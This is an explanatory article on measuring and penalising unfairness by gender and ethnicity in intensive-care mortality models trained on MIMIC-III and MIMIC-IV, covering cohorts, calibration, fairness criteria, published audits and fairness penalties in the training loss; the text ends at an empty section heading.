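# Fairness penalties in intensive-care mortality prediction on MIMIC-III: gender, ethnicity, accuracy and calibration

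## What does a mortality model trained on MIMIC-III predict, and how is its fairness measured?

An intensive-care mortality model uses measurements from the first day or two of a patient's stay to estimate the probability that the patient will die. Doctors have computed risk scores by hand since at least the Apgar score for newborns, published in 1952, and the Simplified Acute Physiology Score followed in 1984. Researchers now fit mortality models to tens of thousands of electronic records, very often from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital.

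The error rates of these models differ between groups of patients. A model may miss a larger share of the deaths among men than among women, or wrongly predict death for more survivors in one ethnicity group than in another. One proposed remedy is a fairness penalty, an extra term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) that grows with a chosen difference between groups. Whether the penalty is worth its drawbacks depends a good deal on what the model predicts, for which patients, and which difference the penalty targets.

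### The database

MIMIC-III is the third version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults who had 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Their median age was almost 66, about 56% were male, and 11.5% of admissions ended in death. Hospital mortality was 4.6% for patients whose first unit was cardiac surgery recovery and 14.5% for those who began in the medical intensive care unit.

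The data are free, but researchers must first complete a course on protecting human research participants and sign an agreement that forbids attempts to identify patients. Approval takes at least a week. To protect privacy, the curators removed names and shifted every date into the 22nd century, and patients older than 89 appear with ages above 300.

MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, comes from the same hospital. *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data through language models, reports that version 3 of MIMIC-IV holds roughly 365,000 people and 94,458 intensive-care stays. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* reports that an earlier release of MIMIC-IV covered 2008 to 2019. Because the two databases also share some years, checking a result on both is not really an independent test.

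### Two versions of the task

Hardly anyone trains on the whole of MIMIC-III. Researchers first cut it down to a cohort, and two sets of cuts have become common.

*Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) defines a benchmark for predicting whether an intensive-care patient will die before leaving hospital. The model's inputs are 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and glucose, from the first 48 hours of the stay. The benchmark excludes patients under 18, admissions with several intensive-care stays or a transfer between units, and stays shorter than 48 hours. This leaves 21,139 stays, and in 2,797 of them (13.23%) the patient died before leaving hospital.

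The other cohort comes from *MIMIC-Extract* (Wang, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), a software pipeline that turns the raw records into hourly series. It keeps the first intensive-care stay of each patient aged 15 or older, if the stay lasted between twelve hours and ten days. The default cohort has 34,472 patients. For mortality prediction, the model uses only the first 24 hours of data, and the patient must have at least 30 hours of data.

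The six-hour gap helps prevent the model from "predicting" deaths that the bedside staff already know are coming. If a patient in a 48-hour task dies half an hour after the window closes, the record probably already contains the last-minute treatments. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of the 48-hour benchmark, which to their knowledge has no such gap. The criticism seems fair, and it means that some of the benchmark's easiest correct predictions may be of little use.

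Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, rebuilt the 24-hour cohort for their fairness experiments. After they applied the timing rule and an upper age limit of 89, the cohort had 26,170 patients, of whom about 9.4% died in hospital. This rate is lower than in the 48-hour cohort, as expected, because a 48-hour minimum removes people who recover quickly. Cohorts differ even within one benchmark. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, used the 48-hour task but also required clinical notes, and their cohort had a death rate of about 11%. Mortality on MIMIC-III therefore has no single base rate (the share of a group's patients who die), and error rates from papers with different cohorts are not directly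 comparable.

Bakumenko and colleagues imagine a hospital using the predictions to show a ranked list of patients on the unit's dashboard after 48 hours. A score above a locally chosen threshold would prompt a nurse or a rapid-response team to look at the patient, and might lead to closer monitoring, a specialist consultation or an earlier conversation about the goals of care. Severity scores can also be used to ration care. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* sorted patients by cut-offs taken from proposals for allocating ventilators during COVID-19, and under such a rule a high score may count against the patient. A flag can therefore help or harm a patient, which matters whenever one group receives more flags than another.

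### Death rates by gender and ethnicity

For the 24-hour cohort, Pfohl and colleagues give these figures:

| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Died in intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11,108 | 10.2% | 5.93% |
| Men | 15,062 | 8.89% | 5.07% |
| White | 18,531 | 8.95% | 5.10% |
| Other | 7,639 | 10.6% | 6.24% |

The differences are modest, between one and two percentage points for hospital deaths, but they matter a great deal to what follows.

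These figures alone are not evidence of worse care. Hospital mortality in this cohort rises from 3.9% in the youngest patients to 14.0% in those aged 75 and over, and the women are older. In the larger default cohort of Wang and colleagues, 48% of the women are over 70, compared with 36% of the men. Men also make up two thirds of the patients in the cardiac surgery unit, where few patients die. Age and type of admission could plausibly explain much of the gender difference, but summary counts are not enough to establish this.

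*Peeking into a black box* notes that every stay has gender recorded as either female or male. Some papers call this field sex, and Pfohl and colleagues point out that the formal definition of "gender" in their version of the data refers to biological sex.

The ethnicity data are much messier. US federal guidance treats race and ethnicity as separate questions, with five categories for race and two for ethnicity, but MIMIC-III has one text column for both. According to MIT's documentation, the column comes from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer records, and its value sometimes changes between admissions for the same patient. Such changes are less reasonable for ethnicity than for marital status. The column also has many labels. The 13,980 patients in *Improving Equity in Deep Learning Medical Applications with the Gerchberg-Saxton Algorithm* came from 36 racial and ethnic groups.

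A few thousand deaths are too few to estimate 36 error rates reliably, so researchers merge ethnic categories into broader groups. Even these can be small. The default cohort of Wang and colleagues has 24,643 White patients, 2,667 Black, 1,137 Hispanic and 842 Asian, plus 5,183 under "other". At a death rate near 10%, about 84 of the Asian patients would have died, and a test set with a tenth of the cohort would include about eight of those deaths. If a model missed one more of the eight, the group's false negative rate would rise by about 12 percentage points, so estimates for small groups need error bars before anyone acts on them. Pfohl and colleagues kept five groups in a much larger Stanford database, but on MIMIC-III they combined all non-White patients as "Other" because the separate groups had too few deaths.

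Other teams group patients differently. *Comparison between machine learning methods for mortality prediction for sepsis patients* uses five groups, including an "other" group for Native Americans, Pacific Islanders, people of several races and people whose race the hospital didn't specify. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* compares non-Hispanic white patients with all nonwhite patients, and excludes anyone whose entry is unknown or who declined to answer. "Other" can therefore include Black patients in one paper but not in another. Merging groups can also hide differences between them. If a model misses more deaths than average among Black patients and fewer among Asian patients, its error rate for the merged group may look close to average. Pfohl and colleagues also worry that using these categories at all suggests that each is a homogeneous population,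 when racial categories are social constructions with a history of racism behind them.

### One ward, one threshold, four outcomes

An imaginary ward of 100 patients, 40 women and 60 men, helps explain the performance measures. Of these patients, 13 will die in hospital, close to the rate in the 48-hour benchmark. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model gives each patient one of only three risk scores.

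| | Women | Men | Whole ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Patients with a score of 5% (deaths) | 20 (1) | 40 (2) | 60 (3) |
| Patients with a score of 10% (deaths) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 20 (2) |
| Patients with a score of 40% (deaths) | 10 (4) | 10 (4) | 20 (8) |

A risk score triggers nothing until someone picks a threshold. Suppose the staff decide to review every patient with a score of 30% or more. The model then flags 20 people. Eight of them die (true positives) and 12 survive (false positives). Among the 80 whom the model leaves alone, five die (false negatives) and 75 survive (true negatives). All the threshold-based measures come from these four counts:

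- True positive rate, also called sensitivity or recall: 8 of the 13 who died, or 61.5%.
- False negative rate (FNR): the other 5 of the 13, or 38.5%.
- False positive rate (FPR): 12 of the 87 survivors, or 13.8%.
- Accuracy: 8 + 75 correct out of 100, or 83%.

Lowering the threshold to 10% would flag 40 patients and catch 10 of the 13 deaths, but it would also raise the FPR to 34.5%, and no threshold improves both the FPR and the share of deaths caught.

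Accuracy is a poor guide when few patients die. A rule that flags nobody would be right for 87 patients in this ward, more than the model, but would miss every death. The random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that Wang and colleagues trained to predict hospital mortality was 90.7% accurate at a threshold of 50%, but its F1 score was only 19.6 out of 100. F1 is high only when a model flags most of the patients who die and few who survive. Flagging nobody would be about 90.6% accurate in the replica of that cohort.

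Net benefit corrects this by weighing the two kinds of mistake. A 30% threshold implies that one needless flag does 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, times as much harm as one correct flag does good. The model's net benefit on the ward is then (8 − 0.43 × 12)/100, or about 0.029 per patient. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the model is worth using by this measure.

### Ranking and calibration

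Two further measures look at the scores themselves and need no threshold.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. The ward has 13 × 87 = 1,131 such pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in 714 of them, and 303 are ties, so the AUROC is (714 + 151.5)/1,131, or 0.77. It is named for the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the FPR at every threshold, which has the same value. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Bakumenko and colleagues report that models on the 48-hour benchmark typically score between 0.87 and 0.90.

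AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score would leave it at 0.77 but ruin the model's calibration, because the predicted death rate in its top group would be 80% when 40% will die. A model is well calibrated if, among patients with a predicted risk of p, a share p die. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked this by sorting predictions into ten bins and plotting the average prediction in each against the observed death rate. Their neural networks looked reasonably calibrated, while logistic regression, a simpler linear model, consistently overestimated the risk of death. They add that a standard correction to the scores after training would fix this. Pfohl and colleagues reduce the plot to one number, the absolute calibration error, which is the average squared distance between predicted risk and estimated death rate. A signed version also shows whether the model overestimates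 or underestimates risk.

Calibration matters in practice because staff choose a threshold according to risk. If they want to review every patient with a risk of death above 30%, but only 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% die, they will also review patients whose risk is well below 30%.

### Four definitions of fairness

The common fairness criteria compare these quantities between groups. Here, Y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, S is the risk score, Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient, and A is the patient's group.

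Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men)

The ward fails this test because the model flags 10 of 40 women (25%) and 10 of 60 men (16.7%). A stricter form requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group, written S ⊥ A, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The ward fails that too, because the average score is 15% for women and 11.7% for men. The definition ignores who dies, which makes it an odd fit for a medical risk score, but it can still reveal that one group stands to receive more of whatever follows from a flag.

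Equal opportunity looks only at the patients who died, and asks that the model caught them at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = women) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = men)

Here the model correctly predicts death for 4 of the 6 women who died (66.7%) and 4 of the 7 men who died (57.1%). The false negative rate (FNR) is therefore 33.3% for women and 42.9% for men. The error-rate gap, which is the absolute difference between two groups' error rates, is 9.5 points. In terms of scores, the condition is S ⊥ A | Y = 1, meaning that the score is independent of gender among patients who died. It isn't met here, because the average score was 29% for the women who died and 26% for the men.

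Equalised odds extends the same requirement to survivors, so FPRs must match as well (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, or S ⊥ A | Y for the scores). The model flags 6 of 34 surviving women (17.6%) and 6 of 53 surviving men (11.3%), a gap of 6.3 points. Women are thus more likely than men to be flagged both among patients who die and among those who survive. This leaves men worse served if a flag brings a nurse, but if a flag lowers a patient's priority for a ventilator, the surviving women it flags have the stronger complaint.

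Calibration within groups asks whether a given score means the same thing for everyone, and means what it says:

P(Y = 1 | S = p, A = a) = p, for every score p and every group a

The ward's scores are calibrated for both women and men. Among patients with a score of 40%, 4 in 10 women and 4 in 10 men die, and the scores of 10% and 5% also match the death rates in both groups. A weaker condition, sufficiency, requires only that patients with the same score die at the same rate whatever their group (Y ⊥ A | S). Doubling every score would preserve sufficiency but break calibration. Pfohl and colleagues measure departures from sufficiency with a relative calibration error, which compares a group's death rate at each score with that of the whole population.

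So a model can be perfectly calibrated for women and men and still fail the other three criteria. The same conflict arises outside this invented example whenever base rates differ, unless the model predicts perfectly.

The threshold-based versions of a criterion depend on the threshold chosen. Lowering the ward's threshold from 30% to 10% widens the FNR gap between women and men from 9.5 to 11.9 points, even though the model is unchanged. The score-based versions avoid this dependence because groups with matching score distributions have matching flag rates at every threshold, but this also makes them harder to meet. To measure a model's shortfall, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, using either the difference in average score or the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. The average is simpler,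 but two groups can have the same average and still have very different shares of patients above the threshold.

Pfohl and colleagues warn against relying on a fifth option, comparing AUROC group by group. This comparison can miss differences in how the model ranks patients from different groups against each other, which matter because a real ranking puts everyone on one list. In the ward, the AUROC is nearly equal, at 0.77 among the women and 0.76 among the men. But a woman who died had a higher score than a surviving man 82% of the time, counting ties as half, while a man who died had a higher score than a surviving woman only 70% of the time. If the staff work down the list from the top, the dying men are more likely to wait behind women who would have survived anyway.

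## How unequal are mortality predictions before any penalty is added?

In most audits of ordinary mortality models on MIMIC data, performance is similar for women and men. Differences between ethnicity groups are larger but less consistent, and they depend on the measure. One bedside score ranks patients by risk about equally well in every ethnicity group, yet overpredicts deaths among Black and Hispanic patients by about 50%. Ranking performance differs more by age than by gender or ethnicity.

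### The benchmark model in Boston and at Stanford

*Peeking into a black box* audits a neural network from the 48-hour benchmark. The team reproduced the model on MIMIC-III, tested it on 6,407 intensive-care stays at Stanford, and retrained it on the Stanford data. At each stage they compared groups by AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged patients who die. They also compared each group's average predicted risk with its death rate.

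| | MIMIC-III | Same model at Stanford | Retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| Deaths flagged at a 50% threshold | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Ranking, women and men | No notable difference | No notable difference | Somewhat better for women |
| Ranking, Black and White patients | Worse for Black patients | Worse for Black patients | Much worse for Black patients |
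| Ranking, Medicaid and private insurance | Worse for Medicaid | No clear difference | Worse for Medicaid |

The team expected predictions to be worse for groups with higher death rates, so they looked for gaps that death rates could not explain. In the MIMIC-III test set, 9.7% of Black patients and 11.3% of White patients died, yet the model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with very low incomes, died about as often as privately insured patients (8.5% and 8.3%), but the model's predictions for them were also worse.

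Calibration, however, varied by ethnicity and hospital. On MIMIC-III the model predicted an average risk of 10.4% when 11.6% of patients died, and the shortfall was similar for women and men. It overestimated risk for Hispanic patients. At Stanford the same model predicted an average risk of 7.0% when 10.2% of patients died, and it underestimated women's risk more than men's. A hospital that checked for gender differences only on MIMIC-III would have missed this one.

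After retraining, the model ranked Black patients by risk far less accurately than patients in any other ethnicity group, but its average calibration was best for Black patients. These results are compatible because a model that gave every Black patient in that test set a risk of 7.3%, their death rate, would be exactly right on average without distinguishing those who died from those who survived.

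These group results are based on few deaths. The whole Stanford cohort had 354 stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death, and the retrained model's test set included only some of those stays. The finding is more persuasive because it appeared at all three stages. Its cause is unclear. Black patients are a small group in both databases, but MIMIC-III has even fewer Asian and Hispanic patients, and they did not have the same problem.

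### Fair in the preprint, unfair in the journal

One audit of MIMIC-IV has two versions with rather different summaries. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) called all their models "generally fair" in *MIMIC-IF*. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) wrote in the abstract of the journal version, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, that they "do observe the unfairness".

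The experiment is the same in both. The team trained five neural networks on the first 24 hours of 43,005 stays and computed AUROC separately by ethnicity, gender, age, insurance and marital status. The weakest network had an AUROC of 0.900 overall and 0.832 for the demographic group with its lowest score, while the strongest had 0.955 and 0.918. The largest gap between groups within any attribute was 0.08, and differences by gender and ethnicity were small. Among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, the largest gap rose to 0.11. For the smallest demographic group of these patients, the weakest network had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance, and the strongest had 0.862. Choosing a better model can therefore greatly improve predictions for the patients on whom a weak model performs worst.

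The table of AUROCs did not change between the versions, and the journal version's results section still describes the predictors as "in general fair". The unfairness reported in the journal abstract is in treatment and in the models' use of ethnicity, rather than in predictive performance. Black patients were less likely to receive mechanical ventilation and received it for less time, and the models relied on the ethnicity field more heavily for some groups than for others. Meng and colleagues warn that unmeasured medical differences could explain the disparity in ventilation.

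Even the "generally fair" verdict applies only to how well the models rank patients within each group, because it is based on AUROC. The team chose AUROC partly because it combines false positives and false negatives across thresholds, but similar AUROCs don't guarantee similar error rates. In the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, the two AUROCs differed by only 0.01 while the FNRs differed by 9.5 points.

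Meng and colleagues also found that groups with higher death rates had lower AUROCs, with a correlation of −0.92. AUROC does not inherently depend on the death rate, so something else must link the two. Age is the obvious candidate, since the oldest patients had the highest death rate and the models were worst at ranking them by risk.

### Errors in predictions from clinical notes

An older audit, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), used text instead of vital signs. It drew on staff notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care for 25,879 adults in MIMIC-III, leaving out discharge notes and anyone who stayed 48 hours or less. The inputs were the frequencies of the 10,000 most common words, weighted so that words found in nearly every note got little weight. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on half of the patients, tuned it on a quarter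 and tested it on the rest. Ethnicity was not an input. The model's AUROC was 0.81, which is low by current standards.

The main result is that overall error, measured on the risk scores themselves, differed significantly across the five ethnicity groups (p < 0.001). Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error and Hispanic patients the lowest. White patients did not have the lowest error, although they made up 71% of the cohort and were the largest group in the training data.

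In the supplement, Chen and colleagues computed FNR and FPR separately, and the confidence intervals of most ethnicity groups overlapped. Asian patients were the exception, with a high FPR and a low FNR. Taken alone, these results might well suggest that the model mostly treats ethnicity groups equally, although the main result points to unequal treatment.

Death rates probably explain part of the discrepancy. A group's overall error is a weighted average of its two error rates:

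overall error = death rate × FNR + (1 − death rate) × FPR

In this cohort, 10.3% of Hispanic patients died, compared with 18.4% of patients in the "Other" group. A model with an FNR of 60% and an FPR of 5% in both groups would satisfy equalised odds, but it would be wrong about 10.7% of Hispanic patients and 15.1% of patients in the "Other" group. This is because it would be wrong more often about patients who die than about those who survive, and a larger share of the "Other" group died.

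This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Black and Hispanic patients had almost the same death rate (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different overall errors.

Chen and colleagues then looked for types of patients among whom the gaps between groups were especially large. They used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, to sort the content of the notes into 50 topics. For the cancer topic, the error rate ranged from 12.3% among Hispanic patients to 30.2% in the "Other" group. For a topic about arteries and aneurysms, it ranged from 3.8% to 20.4%, with the same two groups at the extremes. In some topics, the groups were within a few points of each other. Some of the largest gaps are presumably due to chance, since the team picked them out of 50 topics, but they suggest that a modest average gap can hide a large one among patients with a particular illness.

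### Bias, variance and noise

The same error gap between two groups can have different causes. Chen and colleagues separate these causes by imagining the same kind of model trained many times, each time on a new random sample of patients. They then compare three predictions for a patient with record x in group a: ŷ, from one training run; ỹ, the majority vote of all the runs; and y\*, the best possible prediction from x and a. Let L be 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match.

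- Noise is the expected value of L(y\*, Y), or how often the best possible prediction is wrong. It is above zero whenever the recorded variables do not settle who dies.
- Bias is L(y\*, ỹ), which is 1 if the typical model disagrees with the best prediction.
- Variance is the expected value of L(ỹ, ŷ), or how often a single training run disagrees with the majority.

Averaging over the patients in group a gives its expected error:

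error(a) = N(a) + B(a) + V(a)

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

Γ = |(N(0) − N(1)) + (B(0) − B(1)) + (V(0) − V(1))|

For yes-or-no predictions, the averages need weights. For example, variance counts as negative for patients whose majority vote differs from the best prediction, because disagreeing with the majority then helps. The same formula works for the FNR if the averages include only patients who died, and for the FPR if they include only survivors.

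Suppose a model's error is 15% for women, made up of 10 points of noise, 3 of bias and 2 of variance, and 11% for men, made up of 8 points of noise, 2 of bias and 1 of variance. Half of the four-point gap then comes from noise. If men instead had 4 points of bias and 3 of variance, both groups would have an error of 15%. There would be no gap in overall error for an audit to detect, even though the model fitted men worse and women were harder to predict.

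Each part needs a different remedy. A difference in bias means that the type of model suits one group better, and a more flexible model may help. For example, a straight line might fit the relation between age and risk for men but not for women. A difference in variance often arises because one group has few patients, and more data from that group may reduce it. A difference in noise requires measuring something new about the patients, because neither a better algorithm nor more patients of the same kind will remove it.

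Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different levels of noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gains new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model. A fairness penalty adds no information about the patients, so where the gap comes from noise, the penalty can close it only by moving some predictions away from the best available ones. Chen and colleagues think this trade makes sense only when the model is already close to the best possible and no further variables can be measured.

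It is hard to apply the split to real data. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled patients, but with thousands of inputs they cannot easily tell bias from noise. For the clinical notes the team used learning curves, which describe how error falls as the number of training patients n grows:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks with more data. The floor δ contains the noise and whatever bias would remain with unlimited data. Error fell in every ethnicity group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. For cancer patients, the curves suggested that more training data would not help, so the team recommended adding laboratory results and a more detailed history. They did not quantify each of the three parts for mortality, and they caution that δ is difficult to estimate from samples of practical size. It is therefore still unknown how much of the ethnicity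 gap on MIMIC-III is noise.

### Bedside scores by ethnicity

A learned model would usually replace or supplement a severity score that hospitals already use, so the gaps in those scores are a fairer comparison than perfection. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* includes a test on MIMIC-III of OASIS, a score based on ten variables from the first 24 hours:

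| Group | Predicted death rate | Actual death rate | Actual ÷ predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 11.8% | 7.5% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Black | 13.5% | 9.1% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| White | 14.1% | 11.4% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Asian | 13.9% | 13.1% | 0.95 | 0.77 |

OASIS ranks patients about equally well in all four groups, so an audit based on AUROC alone would miss that it overpredicts deaths in every group, and far more so for Hispanic and Black patients. The same team tested APACHE IVa, a score with 142 variables, on the eICU database of 208 US hospitals. The pattern was similar but milder, with ratios of 0.67 for Black patients, 0.73 for Hispanic, 0.76 for White and 0.77 for Asian patients. Improvements in care after a score is developed can cause it to overpredict deaths, but this should affect all groups to a similar degree.

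The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) adds up points for dysfunction in six organ systems, giving a total from 0 to 24. It doesn't give a probability of death, but several US plans for rationing ventilators ranked patients by it. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 Black and White patients in eICU. Both groups had a median score of 4. Under one of the plans, a score below 6 would have put 66.9% of Black and 68.0% of White patients in the highest-priority tier, which is close to demographic parity.

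Within that tier, however, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. When Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, the odds of death were 35% lower for Black patients. In a shortage, some Black patients would therefore have lost priority to White patients with no better chance of survival. At scores of 9 to 11, though, a slightly higher share of Black patients than White patients died (26.2% and 23.8%), a difference that could be chance.

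One possible cause of the overprediction is SOFA's kidney component, which uses blood creatinine. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function, and Miller and colleagues found that Black patients died less often at the same kidney score. Age is another possible cause, because the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average and SOFA does not include age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* tested this by adding age to the score. In its first cohort, SOFA alone predicted 23.6% mortality for Black patients, SOFA with age predicted 22.7%, and 20.5% died. In a second cohort, the figures were 13.6%, 13.4% and 12.0%. Age accounts for some of the overprediction but apparently not most of it, and OASIS overpredicts for Black patients even though it includes age.

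Learned models rank patients much better than SOFA does. In *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, a model built from many small decision trees had an AUROC of 0.871 for mortality, against 0.730 for SOFA. A learned model could therefore serve Black patients better than current practice does and still have a wider gap in ranking between Black and White patients. The benchmark model seems to have done this compared with OASIS, so someone who looked only at the gap would prefer the older score.

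### Gender and missing ethnicity in newer audits

Researchers validated SOFA-2, a revised score published in October 2025, on more than three million admissions but did not systematically check its performance by demographic group. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did so for 64,015 patients from MIMIC-IV in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. The AUROC was 0.77 for both women and men. Calibration differed slightly, with women's odds of dying in intensive care roughly 13% higher than their scores implied and men's about 9% lower.

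Learned models also show small gender gaps in ranking. In *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, the AUROC was 0.864 for women and 0.877 for men, with overlapping confidence intervals. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes the gender differences as modest for a MIMIC-IV model that predicts death within 30 days. That model's AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.914 across ethnicity groups and varied more with age, falling from 0.955 in patients under 50 to 0.853 in those aged 80 or more. SOFA-2's AUROC fell even more with age, from 0.85 in patients under 45 to 0.72 in those aged 75 or more.

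Ellen and colleagues found that patients with unknown ethnicity had nearly twice the odds of death that SOFA-2 implied. These patients made up 14.3% of the cohort, and 14.1% of them died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% overall. Some were perhaps too ill to answer questions on arrival. Among patients with recorded ethnicity, AUROC ranged from 0.74 for Asian patients to 0.79 for Black patients, and no group differed significantly from White patients.

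This casts doubt on the "Other" group in the older audits. *Peeking into a black box* puts every MIMIC-III patient into one of five groups, and "Other" accounts for 13.8% of the stays, with a death rate of 18.7%. Native Americans make up only about 0.1% of the database, so much of this group probably consists of patients with no recorded ethnicity. The high error that Chen and colleagues found for "Other" may therefore reflect missing records more than ethnicity. Meng and colleagues dropped patients with unclear entries, which could have made their models look fairer than they would be on a real ward.

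Error rates at a threshold are the least stable measure. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV and flagged patients with a score above 50%. Before any correction, it wrongly flagged about 31% of survivors on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and about 23% of those on Medicaid. The benchmark model on MIMIC-III, at the same nominal threshold, wrongly flagged only 2.1% of all survivors. An eight-point gap between groups is hardly possible when the rates are that low. The MIMIC-IV network's scores also look badly calibrated. At those error rates, only about a third of the flagged patients would die, whereas more than half would if the scores were calibrated.

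## How is a fairness penalty added to a mortality model?

Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss takes little code, but its effect depends on which difference the penalty measures, which patients it is computed on, and how much weight it has.

### The penalised objective

Pfohl and colleagues train their models to minimise

average of L(y, f_θ(x)) + λR

- x is a patient's record, and y is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not.
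- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ(x) is the risk score that the model computes from the record.
- L is the ordinary prediction loss for one patient, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A score of 0.8 costs 0.22 if the patient died and 1.61 if the patient survived.
- R is the fairness penalty. It is zero when the chosen difference between groups vanishes and positive otherwise.
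- λ is the penalty weight, a number that the team sets before training. At zero, training is the ordinary kind.

Neural networks usually learn from small random batches of patients. With a penalty, one training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of patients, with their records, outcomes and groups.
2. Compute a risk score for each patient.
3. Average the prediction loss over the batch.
4. Compute R from the scores and groups, and for most criteria the outcomes too.
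5. Add λR to the average loss, and work out how the total would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient).
6. Move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Without a penalty, training skips step 4, and step 5 uses only the prediction loss. Adding a penalty with *fairret*, a software library of such penalties (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), takes only a couple of extra lines in the usual training loop. Buyl and colleagues also point out that "regulariser", the other common name for R, is a little misleading. Ordinary regularisation keeps a model simple so that it works better on new data, whereas a fairness penalty steers training towards models that meet a fairness criterion.

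### Differences in average score

The simplest penalty compares averages. Let m(a) be the mean risk score in group a, and m the mean over all patients. Then

R = Σ_a (m(a) − m)²

where the sum runs over the groups. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and makes large differences count disproportionately.

This version targets demographic parity because it does not depend on which patients died. To target other criteria, Pfohl and colleagues apply the same formula to different groups of patients. In the table, m₁ is a mean over patients who died and m₀ is a mean over survivors.

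| Criterion | Patients compared | R |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Σ_a (m(a) − m)² |
| Equal opportunity | Those who died | Σ_a (m₁(a) − m₁)² |
| Equalised odds | Those who died, and separately the survivors | Σ_a (m₁(a) − m₁)² + Σ_a (m₀(a) − m₀)² |

The same change of patients works for the other penalties below. The criteria in all three rows require only equal averages, so they are weaker than the score-based ones.

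### What the penalty weight does

Suppose that 40% of the patients who died are women, with a mean score of 0.45, and 60% are men, with a mean score of 0.55. The overall mean among those who died is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. The equal-opportunity penalty is then

R = (0.45 − 0.51)² + (0.55 − 0.51)² = 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.0052

If the prediction loss is 0.30, the total depends on λ as follows:

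| λ | Added to the loss | Total | Penalty's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00052 | 0.30052 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.0052 | 0.3052 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.352 | 14.8% |

These shares understate the penalty's effect, because training depends on how the total changes, not on its size. If the figures come from a batch of 100 patients in which four women and six men died, raising the score of one of those men from 0.55 to 0.56 lowers the average prediction loss by about 0.00018, because he died. It also widens the gender gap and raises R by about 0.00017. At λ = 1 the two effects almost cancel, although the penalty makes up less than 2% of the total. At λ = 10 the penalty's effect is nearly ten times as large as the effect on prediction loss, so training lowers his score even though he died.

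Both terms favour higher scores for the women who died. But R is zero whether the women's mean rises to 0.55, the men's falls to 0.45, or both fall to 0.10. R does not favour the first outcome over the other two, and only the prediction loss discourages those.

A model that gives every patient the same score has no gap. With ten deaths in 100 patients, scoring everyone at 10% produces a prediction loss of 0.325 and a penalty of zero. This model has a lower total than the original one when λ is above about 4.8, and at λ = 10 the totals are 0.325 and 0.352. Training would normally find a model better than either, but a large λ can favour one that hardly distinguishes between patients. The danger is different early in training, when the model hasn't learned much, so Buyl and colleagues keep λ at zero for the first 20 of their 100 passes through the data.

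The size of a penalty also depends on the scale on which it measures scores. Halving every score in the example would cut R to a quarter, to 0.0013, although the women's mean would still be 18% below the men's. Buyl and colleagues prevent this by dividing each group's average by the overall average before comparing them. Pfohl and colleagues compare the logarithms of the scores, which has much the same effect. If every woman who died scored 0.45 and every man 0.55, R on the logarithmic scale would be about 0.021, four times the earlier value. On that scale, scores of 0.01 and 0.02 are also further apart than 0.45 and 0.55. The same value of λ can therefore have quite different effects in different papers.

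### Differences between whole distributions

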